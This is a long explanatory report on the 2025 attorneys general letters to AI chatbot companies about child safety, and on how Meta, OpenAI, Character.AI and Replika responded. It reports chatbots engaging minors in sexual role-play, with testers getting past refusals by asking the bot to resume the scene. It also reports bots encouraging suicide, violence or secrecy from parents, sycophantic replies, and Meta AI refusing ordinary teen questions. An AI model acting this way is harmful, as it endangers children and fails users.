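# The August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies on child safety

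## How the letter came about, who signed it and who received it

On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 42 US states and two US territories wrote to the chief executives of 13 companies that offer AI chatbots. News reports had described chatbots holding romantic and sexual conversations with users who presented themselves as children. The attorneys general ended the letter by warning the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The National Association of Attorneys General, or NAAG (2025), sent and published the letter on their behalf.

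### State attorneys general and NAAG

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory. In most states voters elect the attorney general, usually on a party ticket. The office advises state agencies and represents the state in court. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* also describes the attorney general as representing the public interest in areas such as consumer protection.

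State attorneys general usually act against technology companies under consumer protection law, the state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has authorised its attorney general to enforce such a statute, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. While still deciding whether to sue, an attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand that requires a company to hand over documents, a power that most private litigants lack. The attorney general may then tell the company to stop, negotiate a settlement or go to court. NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* lists remedies that include injunctions, civil penalties, restitution for consumers and the loss of a licence. Many cases end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce.

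Criminal powers vary more. Many attorneys general handle criminal appeals and some serious statewide cases, while local prosecutors bring most charges. NAAG's *Powers and Duties* notes that the attorneys general of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute any state crime. All three signed the August letter. The signatories used none of these powers in the letter. NAAG acknowledged in its announcement that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions" and presented it as advance notice to the industry.

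NAAG is a nonpartisan association of the attorneys general of the states, the District of Columbia and the territories. People often use its name for any group of attorneys general acting together, which the law firm Kelley Drye calls a misnomer in *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*. The attorneys general's own offices draft the letters, and NAAG circulates them. Under the procedure in place that year (NAAG, 2025), a letter needed at least two Democratic and two Republican sponsors, who had to give their colleagues at least ten business days to sign. Any change to the draft during circulation, even a grammatical correction, meant starting again. If at least 36 states signed, NAAG sent the letter on its own letterhead. Otherwise, the sponsors had to send it themselves.

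### From the first tests to the August letter

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), by Jeff Horwitz, was published on 26 April and drew on hundreds of test conversations. Meta had built its assistant, Meta AI, into its apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It also let users create chatbot personas, and it had paid celebrities, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, to use their voices. The Journal began testing in January 2025, partly through Instagram accounts with a registered age of 13. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with those accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and a school grade. Bots speaking in the celebrity voices also did this. Meta AI often refused at first or tried to change the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

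Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some force, since the testers were looking for failures and their results don't show how often real children had such conversations. But Meta's staff had found the same fault, and one employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts even if the user claimed to be 13. People familiar with the decision also told the Journal that Meta had loosened its limits on purpose. It had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the product team was being too cautious. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta barred accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI. In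 the Journal's last tests before publication, the assistant still often went along with users who said they were underage.

A month later the attorneys general made their first move. On 27 May Alan Wilson, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, with the signatures of 27 other states' offices beside his own. This May letter took nearly all its facts from the Journal's article. It put six questions to Meta:

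- whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play;
- whether such role-play was still available on its platforms;
- whether users under 18 could reach it;
- whether it was available with personas that presented themselves as under 18;
- whether Meta intended to end access for users under 18;
- whether it intended to end role-play with the under-18 personas.

Wilson asked for answers by 10 June. Whether Meta gave any is not publicly known.

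Republicans held all 28 offices that signed the May letter, so it could not have met NAAG's rules, and it went out on South Carolina's letterhead. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the signers, was already advising every other company with a chatbot to "take heed".

Horwitz had moved to Reuters by the summer, and on 14 August he reported on an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids,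 report shows*.

Under the Content Risk Standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also comment on a child's attractiveness, and one sample reply marked acceptable was addressed to an eight-year-old. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a further rule against describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Meta's staff had thus prohibited explicit replies to children but allowed romantic ones. The document cautioned that its standards did not necessarily reflect ideal or preferred replies. They set the limits of what Meta would accept and do not show how often its chatbots reached those limits.

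Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised document.

This confirmation made the August report harder to dismiss than the April one, because Meta could call a reporter's tests contrived but not rules its own staff had written and approved. Skrmetti drew the same distinction when the August letter came out. He said in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) that a stray algorithm can be fixed, but guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming" are different. The August letter is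 slightly imprecise because it joins two separate provisions when it accuses Meta of approving assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quoted words are Reuters' summary of the deleted passages, and the age comes from the sample reply about a child's appearance. The accusation is still close to what Meta confirmed.

Senators reacted first. On 15 August Josh Hawley (2025), a Missouri Republican, told Zuckerberg that the Senate subcommittee on crime, which he chairs, would investigate. He demanded every draft and version of the Content Risk Standards by 19 September, along with records showing who had decided to change them and when. On 19 August ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) sent Zuckerberg eleven questions, with answers due on 1 September. The questions included whether he would commit to keeping Meta's chatbots out of romantic relationships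 with children and who had approved the original policies. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led the group, and Capitol Releases lists two Republicans among the signers, Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama. In September Edward Markey (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, went further and asked Meta to bar minors from its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe.

Texas acted on its own in the same week. On 18 August its Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio, which lets users build personas, and Character.AI, which lets them talk with invented characters. Unlike the Reuters report, the investigation concerned suspicions that chatbots passed themselves off as mental health professionals and promised confidentiality while the companies logged the conversations and used them for advertising, according to Texas Attorney General's *Attorney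 General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025). Paxton had already issued civil investigative demands. Meta replied that it labels its chatbots as AI, and Character.AI replied that it labels its chatbots as fiction, as JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) reported. Paxton was already investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies over their handling of minors' privacy and safety, an inquiry announced in Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*.

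The August letter came a week after the Texas announcement. It cites the Reuters findings, which were only seven business days old, so the sponsors cannot have given their colleagues the ten business days that NAAG's procedure calls for.

### The signatories

Four attorneys general led the letter: the Republicans Skrmetti and Wilson, and the Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. NAAG requires at least two from each party.

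Attorneys general from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands signed the letter. The letter refers to 44 jurisdictions, and South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs* (2025) correctly describes the signatories as "state and territory attorneys general". Skrmetti's announcement and Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) both say "44 states" in their headlines. Of the 42 state attorneys general, 24 were Republicans and 18 were Democrats. All 24 Republican offices had signed in May, so the August letter added the Democrats and the two territories.

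Eight states did not sign, four with Republican attorneys general (Alabama, Kansas, Montana and Texas) and four with Democratic ones (Maryland, Michigan, Oregon and Wisconsin). The District of Columbia did not sign either. None of the eight states is known to have given a reason. The four Republican offices were probably not indifferent to the subject, since all had signed the May letter. Departure from NAAG, which Alabama, Montana and Texas had announced in 2021 and 2022, is also a weak explanation. Alabama kept signing the association's letters afterwards, as Ad Law Access' *Three State AGs to Leave the National Association of Attorneys General* (2022) pointed out, and Missouri, which also announced its exit in 2022, signed the August letter.

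Later signatures are further evidence that the states missing from the August letter did not oppose it. Alabama, Maryland, Michigan, Montana and Oregon signed the December letter to the same 13 addressees, according to the Hartford Business Journal's list. Kansas and Wisconsin joined NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, a later letter defending the states' power to regulate AI. That leaves Texas, which had its own investigation under way.

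### The recipients

Some of the 13 addressees run companion chatbots, which play a persona and which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The others offer general assistants for questions, writing and everyday tasks. Meta does both, and the Journal had found that, unlike its largest peers, it offered romantic role-play as part of a full range of social interaction.

| Addressee | Main chatbot in August 2025 | Type |
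|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | General assistant |
| Apple | Siri | General assistant |
| Chai AI | Chai | Companion |
| Character Technologies | Character.AI | Companion |
| Google | Gemini | General assistant |
| Luka | Replika | Companion |
| Meta | Meta AI and user-made personas | Both |
| Microsoft | Copilot | General assistant |
| Nomi AI | Nomi | Companion |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | General assistant |
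| Perplexity AI | Perplexity | General assistant, mainly for search |
| Replika | Replika | Companion |
| xAI | Grok | General assistant, with some companion characters |

Luka makes Replika. The letter lists the two separately, at different street addresses in San Francisco, so its 13 addressees are 12 businesses.

News reports and press releases give different numbers of recipients because some leave companies out, not because of that overlap. Skrmetti's release names all 13, and Quartz gives the same total. The Illinois and South Carolina releases name 12, listing Luka and Replika separately but omitting Character Technologies. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* lists 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. NAAG's announcement names only eight, as examples, and none of them is a specialist companion company.

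## What the attorneys general argued

The August letter addresses chief executives, and its argument is at least as much moral as legal. The attorneys general promised to use "every facet of our authority" against "predatory artificial intelligence products", but they also told the companies, "We need you to succeed." They asked the companies not to succeed at children's expense and explained why they held them responsible.

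### Meta's policy as a decision

The attorneys general started from Meta's Content Risk Standards because the document recorded a decision. Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti relied on this in his announcement when he distinguished an algorithm that goes astray from managers who authorise grooming. The attorneys general made the same point in the text NAAG sent out. They accepted that the companies work in "a difficult and uncertain place" and learn as they go. But they said "Meta got it wrong" when it had a chance to exercise judgment in writing its policy.

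The distinction also helps explain the closing warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." A state would struggle to prove that a company knowingly harmed children if its model had misbehaved unexpectedly, but would have an easier time if the company's lawyers and engineers had approved the behaviour in writing.

The attorneys general quoted Reuters' summary as if it were the text of Meta's policy document. They also described the policy as approving "sexualized conversations with minors", which overstates the document's own phrase, "romantic or sensual", though that phrase is nearly as damaging.

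### The evidence beyond Meta

The attorneys general then argued that the problem extended beyond one company. They accused AI companies of repeatedly showing "inability or apathy toward basic obligations to protect children". Their evidence was the May letter, which also concerned Meta, and two lawsuits that they did not name.

One is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) alleges that Character.AI chatbots, most of them playing characters from Game of Thrones, held sexual conversations with the boy. It also alleges that after he wrote of suicidal thoughts, one chatbot repeatedly brought the subject up. Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies,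 and some of the surviving chats are labeled "edited". Garcia acknowledges that she cannot tell whether the original replies in those chats were more or less harmful.

The attorneys general called Garcia's case "a recent lawsuit against Google". Google is a defendant, but Character Technologies ran the chatbot. Two former Google engineers founded that company, and Garcia alleges that Google contributed money, staff and technology to it. In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and licensed the company's model in a deal that she puts at $2.7 billion. Google denies responsibility. Its spokesman said the two companies are "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

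Two Texas families filed the other lawsuit, against the same defendants, in December 2024. In A.F. and A.R.'s *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), A.F. alleges that a Character.AI chatbot presented killing one's parents to her 17-year-old son, J.F., as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. According to BBC's *Chatbot 'encouraged teen to kill parents over screen time limit'*, the chatbot's message mentioned news stories like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse" and expressed some understanding of why this happens. The attorneys general wrote that the chatbot "intimated that a teenager should kill his parents". Their wording is stronger than the message, though A.F. also alleges that another chatbot kept urging J.F. to "just do something" about his parents.

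The attorneys general did not mention the second child in the Texas suit, although her case is closer to the letter's main subject. Her mother, A.R., alleges that the girl began using Character.AI at nine and that the app exposed her to sexualised conversations for almost two years.

Both lawsuits concern the same product. The letter contains no examples from ten of its 13 addressees, and it includes evidence of written approval only for Meta. No court had decided whether the families' allegations were true when the attorneys general wrote, although a judge had let the Garcia case go forward in May 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. Both families' complaints open with a quotation from a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general warned of the dangers of AI to children.

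The attorneys general wrote that such cases were only the ones "with media-friendly hooks" and that there were already signs of "broader structural and systemic harms". They cited no study for this, or for their statement that interactive technology affects developing brains with particular intensity.

### Why the companies owe children protection

The attorneys general called the companies "the most immediate line of defense" because a chatbot company can see what children write and what its product replies, and parents often cannot. In the Texas case, for example, A.F. first searched her son's texts, emails and notes for an explanation of his behaviour. She learned of Character.AI only because he had tried to persuade a sibling to download it. Acting on this argument would require companies to scan children's private conversations, but the attorneys general did not discuss the loss of privacy.

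The attorneys general also wrote that because the companies benefit from children's engagement, they have "a legal obligation to them as consumers". A child need not pay to be a consumer in this sense. Garcia, for instance, alleges that Character.AI benefits from children's subscription fees but more significantly from the personal data in their conversations, which it uses to train its models. Treating children as consumers brings the companies within consumer protection law, but the attorneys general did not explain what the obligation requires.

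The attorneys general also argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a person "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". An adult who had a romantic conversation with an eight-year-old could expect the police to investigate. By the same reasoning, a company should not escape the law by automating that conversation and offering it to millions of users. The attorneys general wrote that the chatbots' conduct "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws".

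Most serious crimes require intent, and nobody can prosecute a chatbot, so a prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew or intended. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Horwitz that producing troubling material is clearly different ethically from letting a user post it, but that the legal difference is unsettled.

Finally, the attorneys general argued that states should warn companies early, before harm becomes widespread. They drew this lesson from social media, which companies had marketed to everyone "heedless of warnings". They said that most people used it well, but that some, especially children, were harmed by dangers the platforms knew about. The attorneys general took part of the blame, writing that "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". In the Illinois Attorney General's announcement, Raoul blamed addictive social media features for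 contributing to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm among young people.

The attorneys general asked the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" and to err on the side of safety. They called "Don't hurt kids" an "easy bright line". That rule is easy to apply to a chatbot that flirts with an eight-year-old, but harder to apply when a depressed 16-year-old wants to talk at night, since a chatbot could do harm by answering badly or by refusing to answer.

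### What the letter left out

The August letter cites no statute, sets no deadline, requests no documents and prescribes no safeguard. NAAG openly acknowledged that it contained no enforcement proposal. In May, South Carolina Attorney General Wilson had sent Meta a more specific letter, with six questions and a date for the answers. The August letter was probably less specific because the coalition was larger and had little time. Forty-four offices with different laws could agree quickly on a warning but would have had to negotiate a list of demands.

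Some of the signatories described the letter as more demanding than it is. The announcements from Tennessee, Illinois and South Carolina all state that the attorneys general "demand" guardrails against sexualising children, but the word "guardrails" does not appear in the letter. Kris Mayes of Arizona said she was demanding "immediate and effective safeguards", in a statement that 404 Media quoted, although the letter does not specify any safeguards.

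In a footnote, the attorneys general set aside two other parts of the Content Risk Standards, which allowed Meta's chatbots to create "verifiably false" content and statements that demean people for characteristics such as race. They wrote that many of them would deal with these later. They also described the rules as covering content "for children", but Horwitz reported that the rules applied to users generally. He also reported that false content had to carry a disclaimer.

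The letter was vague, but it could still help a state that later took one of the companies that received it to court. The company would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned it of the danger to children.

### The December letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general (2025) wrote to the legal representatives of the same 13 addressees. Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and John McCuskey of West Virginia led the group. Thirty-four of the offices that signed the August letter signed this one too, and eight new offices joined them. The ten that did not sign again included those of Skrmetti and Jackson, two leaders of the August letter, and that of California, where most of the companies have their addresses.

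| | August letter | December letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 44 | 42 |
| Leading states | Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee | Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, West Virginia |
| Main concern | Sexualised and other harmful conversations with children | Flattering or misleading replies to any user, and harmful conversations with children |
| Legal basis | Unnamed criminal laws and an obligation to children as consumers | Four kinds of legal duty, with criminal and child-protection statutes cited |
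| Changes requested | None specified | 16 |
| Reply date | None | 16 January 2026 |
| Documents requested | None | None |

The December letter is about adults as well as children. It concerns "sycophantic" replies, which flatter or agree with users to win their approval, and "delusional" ones, which the attorneys general defined as false or likely to mislead. That definition is very broad because it includes any factual error. The letter returns to the false content that the attorneys general had postponed in the August footnote, but it addresses demeaning content only indirectly, by asking companies to report where their models might show bias.

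The attorneys general traced sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that they rate highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the method can teach a model to agree with users even when the users are wrong or in danger. The attorneys general accepted that developers may not intend this.

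Skrmetti had treated an algorithm that goes wrong as a fault that a company can fix. The December signatories went further, arguing that a company may break the law by failing to test for the fault, warn users about it or correct it after release. They also no longer limited their warning to companies that "knowingly" harm children. The law firm Fox Rothschild advised that businesses that only offer another developer's chatbot to consumers might be liable too.

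The evidence about children was also more detailed than in August. The attorneys general listed ten kinds of conversation. In some, chatbots with adult personas pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide this from their parents. In another, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication. But eight of the ten examples cite a single report on Character.AI by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, so the evidence about children was still thin for the rest of the industry.

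The attorneys general named four legal duties: to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and protect children's privacy online. They also cited several states' criminal laws against encouraging crimes, coercing someone into suicide and corrupting the morals of a minor. In one case they cited, Commonwealth v. Carter (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The case shows that words alone can be enough for a conviction, but the defendant was a person. The attorneys general claimed only that developers "may" be accountable for what their chatbots write.

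Two of the 16 changes would directly alter what children see. Companies would have to keep child accounts from receiving unlawful replies that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. They would also have to adapt conversations to the user's age, so that young children do not receive "the same levels of violent and sexual outputs" as adults. Neither change mentions romantic role-play, which prompted the August letter. Both depend on a company knowing which users are children, but none of the 16 requires companies to check.

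The attorneys general also asked companies to give outsiders more information. Companies would regularly assess how their products affect child safety and share the results with independent auditors and with state and federal regulators. They would also publish a protocol on whether and when they report conversations about illegal drugs, violence or self-harm to parents, police or mental health professionals. A company could satisfy this request by publishing a policy of never reporting them. The attorneys general's most far-reaching request was that companies recall a chatbot if they could not stop its dangerous replies, and they pointed to the federal checklist for consumer product recalls.

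In the December letter, the attorneys general asked each company to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and to meet officials from Pennsylvania and New Jersey (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). William Tong of Connecticut said he expected the states to stay active in the coming year because of an "inexcusable federal vacuum" (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). Unlike a civil investigative demand, the letter did not oblige any company to reply, and it set no penalty for missing the deadline.

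## How the companies responded

### Replies to the two letters

The August letter did not ask for a reply, but Replika responded in comments to 404 Media the next day. Its spokesperson said the company shared the commitment of the attorneys general to protecting children, and called the conduct in the letter "indefensible on any AI platform". The spokesperson said Replika had designed its companion chatbot only for adults and checked ages at sign-up. The spokesperson also listed content filters, guardrails that direct users to sources of help, and tools for reporting problems.

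Replika's defence rests mainly on keeping children out, so its strength depends on the age checks. The spokesperson called them "robust" but did not explain what a new user has to show or how many children get through. The checks matter because some people use Replika for romance. In 2023, the journalist who covered the letter for 404 Media had reported on users' distress when the company removed the chatbot's ability to flirt.

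Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media. Neither Meta nor Google answered the Daily Signal's request for comment, according to Mobley's *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say* (2025). Their silence is weak evidence of indifference, since a company can ignore a reporter and still write privately to an attorney general.

The December letter did ask companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). It said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and point people to help offline. Its statement did not mention outside audits or recalls, which would have given other people a say over its product.

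Microsoft declined to comment, and Character Technologies did not reply to Friedman before publication. Rozen reported in *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025) that Google declined to comment and that Meta and Apple did not immediately respond. No company is known to have published a formal answer to the 16 requests.

### Meta's explanation and its interim changes

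Meta explained its Content Risk Standards before the August letter, in answer to questions from Reuters. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages on children erroneous and "inconsistent with our policies". According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), he said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. By this account, the examples contradicted Meta's existing rules, but Meta had approved the document that contained them. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about.

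On 29 August, four days after the letter, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to refer them to expert help instead. Teenagers would also lose access to many user-created personas, including sexualised ones called "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", and keep only those meant for education and creativity. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025).

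Otway's concession seems to conflict with Stone's explanation. Stone had blamed stray examples that broke Meta's policy, but Meta now acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to talk to teenagers about all these topics, including romance. Both statements can be true if Meta banned sexual role-play with minors but permitted milder romantic talk. But roughly the same distinction appeared in the Content Risk Standards, which makes the deleted passages look less like an accident.

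MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reported that Meta planned to introduce the changes over several weeks, for teenagers' accounts in English-speaking countries. The article also reported that Meta had recently begun supporting two California political committees set up to block or alter bills on AI and on children's use of social media.

### An independent test of Meta AI

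One day before Meta's announcement, Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI. The assessment covered the standalone app and the versions inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, both as a plain assistant and as companion personas. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use any of them.

The assessors found that Meta AI often missed signs that a teenager was in crisis. When prompted, it took part in planning a joint suicide, illegal drug use and bullying campaigns against other students. Some personas claimed to be real people who had families and had seen the teenager "in the hallway". The memory feature, which lets the chatbot recall earlier conversations, made things worse by bringing up extreme weight-loss goals or self-harm again. Meta AI also refused ordinary questions about friendship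 and growing up with replies such as "Sorry, I can't help".

In its announcement, Common Sense Media described these failures as regular but gave no failure rate or number of test conversations. The group was also campaigning against Meta's companions and launched a petition along with its findings. Its results still agree with the Wall Street Journal's tests in April, and a persona claiming to have seen a child in a school hallway is a serious failure even if it is rare.

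Meta's spokesperson responded to reports of this kind by saying the company was "continually learning" how young people use its chatbots and was adding guardrails "as an extra precaution", according to MediaPost. The assessment was done before those guardrails were added, so it cannot show whether they worked. But it suggests that a chatbot Meta has trained to avoid the subject of suicide may give a frightened teenager more of the flat refusals that the assessors criticised.

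Meta later asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to judge replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). It said it was using their feedback to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. This rule is more careful than the August 2025 rule and harder to train a model to follow.

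### Parental controls and the pause on AI characters

In October 2025, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, Meta's name for its personas, or block only particular characters. They would also see the topics their child discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang expected the first controls to reach Instagram early in 2026.

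Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers before the new controls arrived. On 23 January 2026 it added a note to the October announcement saying that, within weeks, teenagers everywhere would lose access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, as well as users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Meta presented this as a product decision, saying that the new version would give people "an even better experience" and that the parental controls would apply to it. Meta is not known to have reopened the characters to teenagers since.

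The pause went further than any of Meta's earlier steps, because it removed the personas instead of trying to make them behave. It left Meta AI itself open to teenagers, though, and the Journal had found that the assistant engaged in sexual role-play too. For the assistant, Meta relied on training and on parents' supervision:

- **April 2026.** Parents could see which topics their child had raised with Meta AI over the past week, such as "Health and Wellbeing", and the categories within each. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) also introduced a council of outside experts to advise on AI products for teenagers.
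- **July 2026.** Meta began alerting parents when a conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. A stricter setting, which parents can choose, made Meta AI decline a wider range of prompts.
- **October 2026.** Meta extended supervision to the standalone Meta AI app, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Parents still see topics and not the conversations themselves.

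The alerts reduce teenagers' privacy. Software scans their chats for signs of danger, and a person reads each flagged chat before Meta tells the parents. When a teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parents anyway, accepting that it will sometimes worry them needlessly. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, supported this approach in Meta's announcement, although he believes teenagers have a right to privacy.

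Most of these tools depend on parents, who must turn on supervision to see topics or receive alerts. Meta says the number of supervised teenagers in the United States more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number or the share of all teenagers. The default protections apply to everyone Meta recognises as a teenager, and include training Meta AI not to hold romantic or sexual conversations with them.

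Meta's measures cover users aged 13 to 17, and it does not officially admit younger children. The example that most disturbed the attorneys general, however, concerned an eight-year-old. In September 2025, Markey told Zuckerberg that the Content Risk Standards repeatedly used children as examples even though Meta claimed to keep them off its platforms. A child under 13 who gives a false birthday gets the teenage protections at best, and only if Meta's software detects the false age.

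Meta's announcements describe how it intends Meta AI to behave but do not report how often it fails to do so. That figure would be useful because the Journal had found gaps in Meta's first restrictions on sexual role-play with minors.

### OpenAI and Character.AI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, the day after the letter. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and has argued in court that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

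On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role-play for the teenager. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice. OpenAI does not show parents the conversations, but it may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress and a human reviewer agrees.

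A teenager can undo the link, though OpenAI then tells the parent, and a teenager who never links an account gets none of these controls. To address these gaps, OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. The software estimates from a user's behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies the protections without a parent's involvement. Adults mistaken for minors have to prove their age.

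Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use the app to make things such as stories and videos with its characters. The change made Character.AI dependent on age checks, as Replika already was, and the company said it would introduce new ones.

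### Whether the letter caused the changes

Meta took its first step, deleting the passages on romantic role-play, because a reporter had asked about them. It had done so by 14 August, eleven days before the attorneys general wrote, so the letter could not have been a cause.

It is less clear whether the letter prompted Meta's interim changes of 29 August. They came four days after it and dealt with its main complaint, romantic conversations with minors. But they also covered eating disorders, which appear in Common Sense Media's findings and not in the letter, and MediaPost described the changes as a response to press investigations. Four days is also little time to plan new training for chatbots on several platforms. Meta had probably started work after the Reuters report, when senators and the Texas attorney general were already demanding answers, though the letter may have sped up the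 announcement.

By the time Meta paused its AI characters in January 2026, Texas and the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, were investigating Meta and other chatbot companies. New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta was due for trial in early February, and Meta's lawyers were trying to exclude testimony about its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). A pending trial gives a company a stronger reason to withdraw a product than a five-month-old letter with no deadline. In September 2023, nearly two years before the letter, Markey had first asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and Meta had replied that it needed teenagers' data to build its models.

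The Raine lawsuit explains OpenAI's parental controls much better than the letter does. OpenAI promised the controls on the day the family sued, and its admission about long conversations addressed the family's complaint, not the attorneys general's. The case that the letter influenced a company is strongest for Character.AI, which cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for ending open-ended chat. Those regulators may have included some of the letter's signatories. But Character.AI was also defending itself against lawsuits by Garcia and the Texas families, and the letter contained no questions, so it cannot have been the source of those the company cited.

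## Whether state law reaches what chatbots say to children, and what the states did next

The companies' changes followed lawsuits and investigations more closely than they followed the August letter. Whether a company will "answer for it" therefore depends largely on whether courts hold it responsible for what its chatbot writes to a child.

### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for content that others supply. If a stranger sends a child a sexual message on Instagram, a court usually cannot treat Meta as the message's publisher. This protection applies to suits by states under their own laws as well as to private suits. It does not cover content that the service helped create.

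Section 230 fits chatbot replies awkwardly. A company can argue that others supplied the content, since the user writes the prompt and the model learned from other people's text, but the company's own model generates the reply. Reuters reported Evelyn Douek's distinction between letting a user post troubling material and producing it, which matters here because Congress wrote Section 230 with users' posts in mind. User-made personas are a harder case than plain assistants because a user describes the character and the company's model generates its replies.

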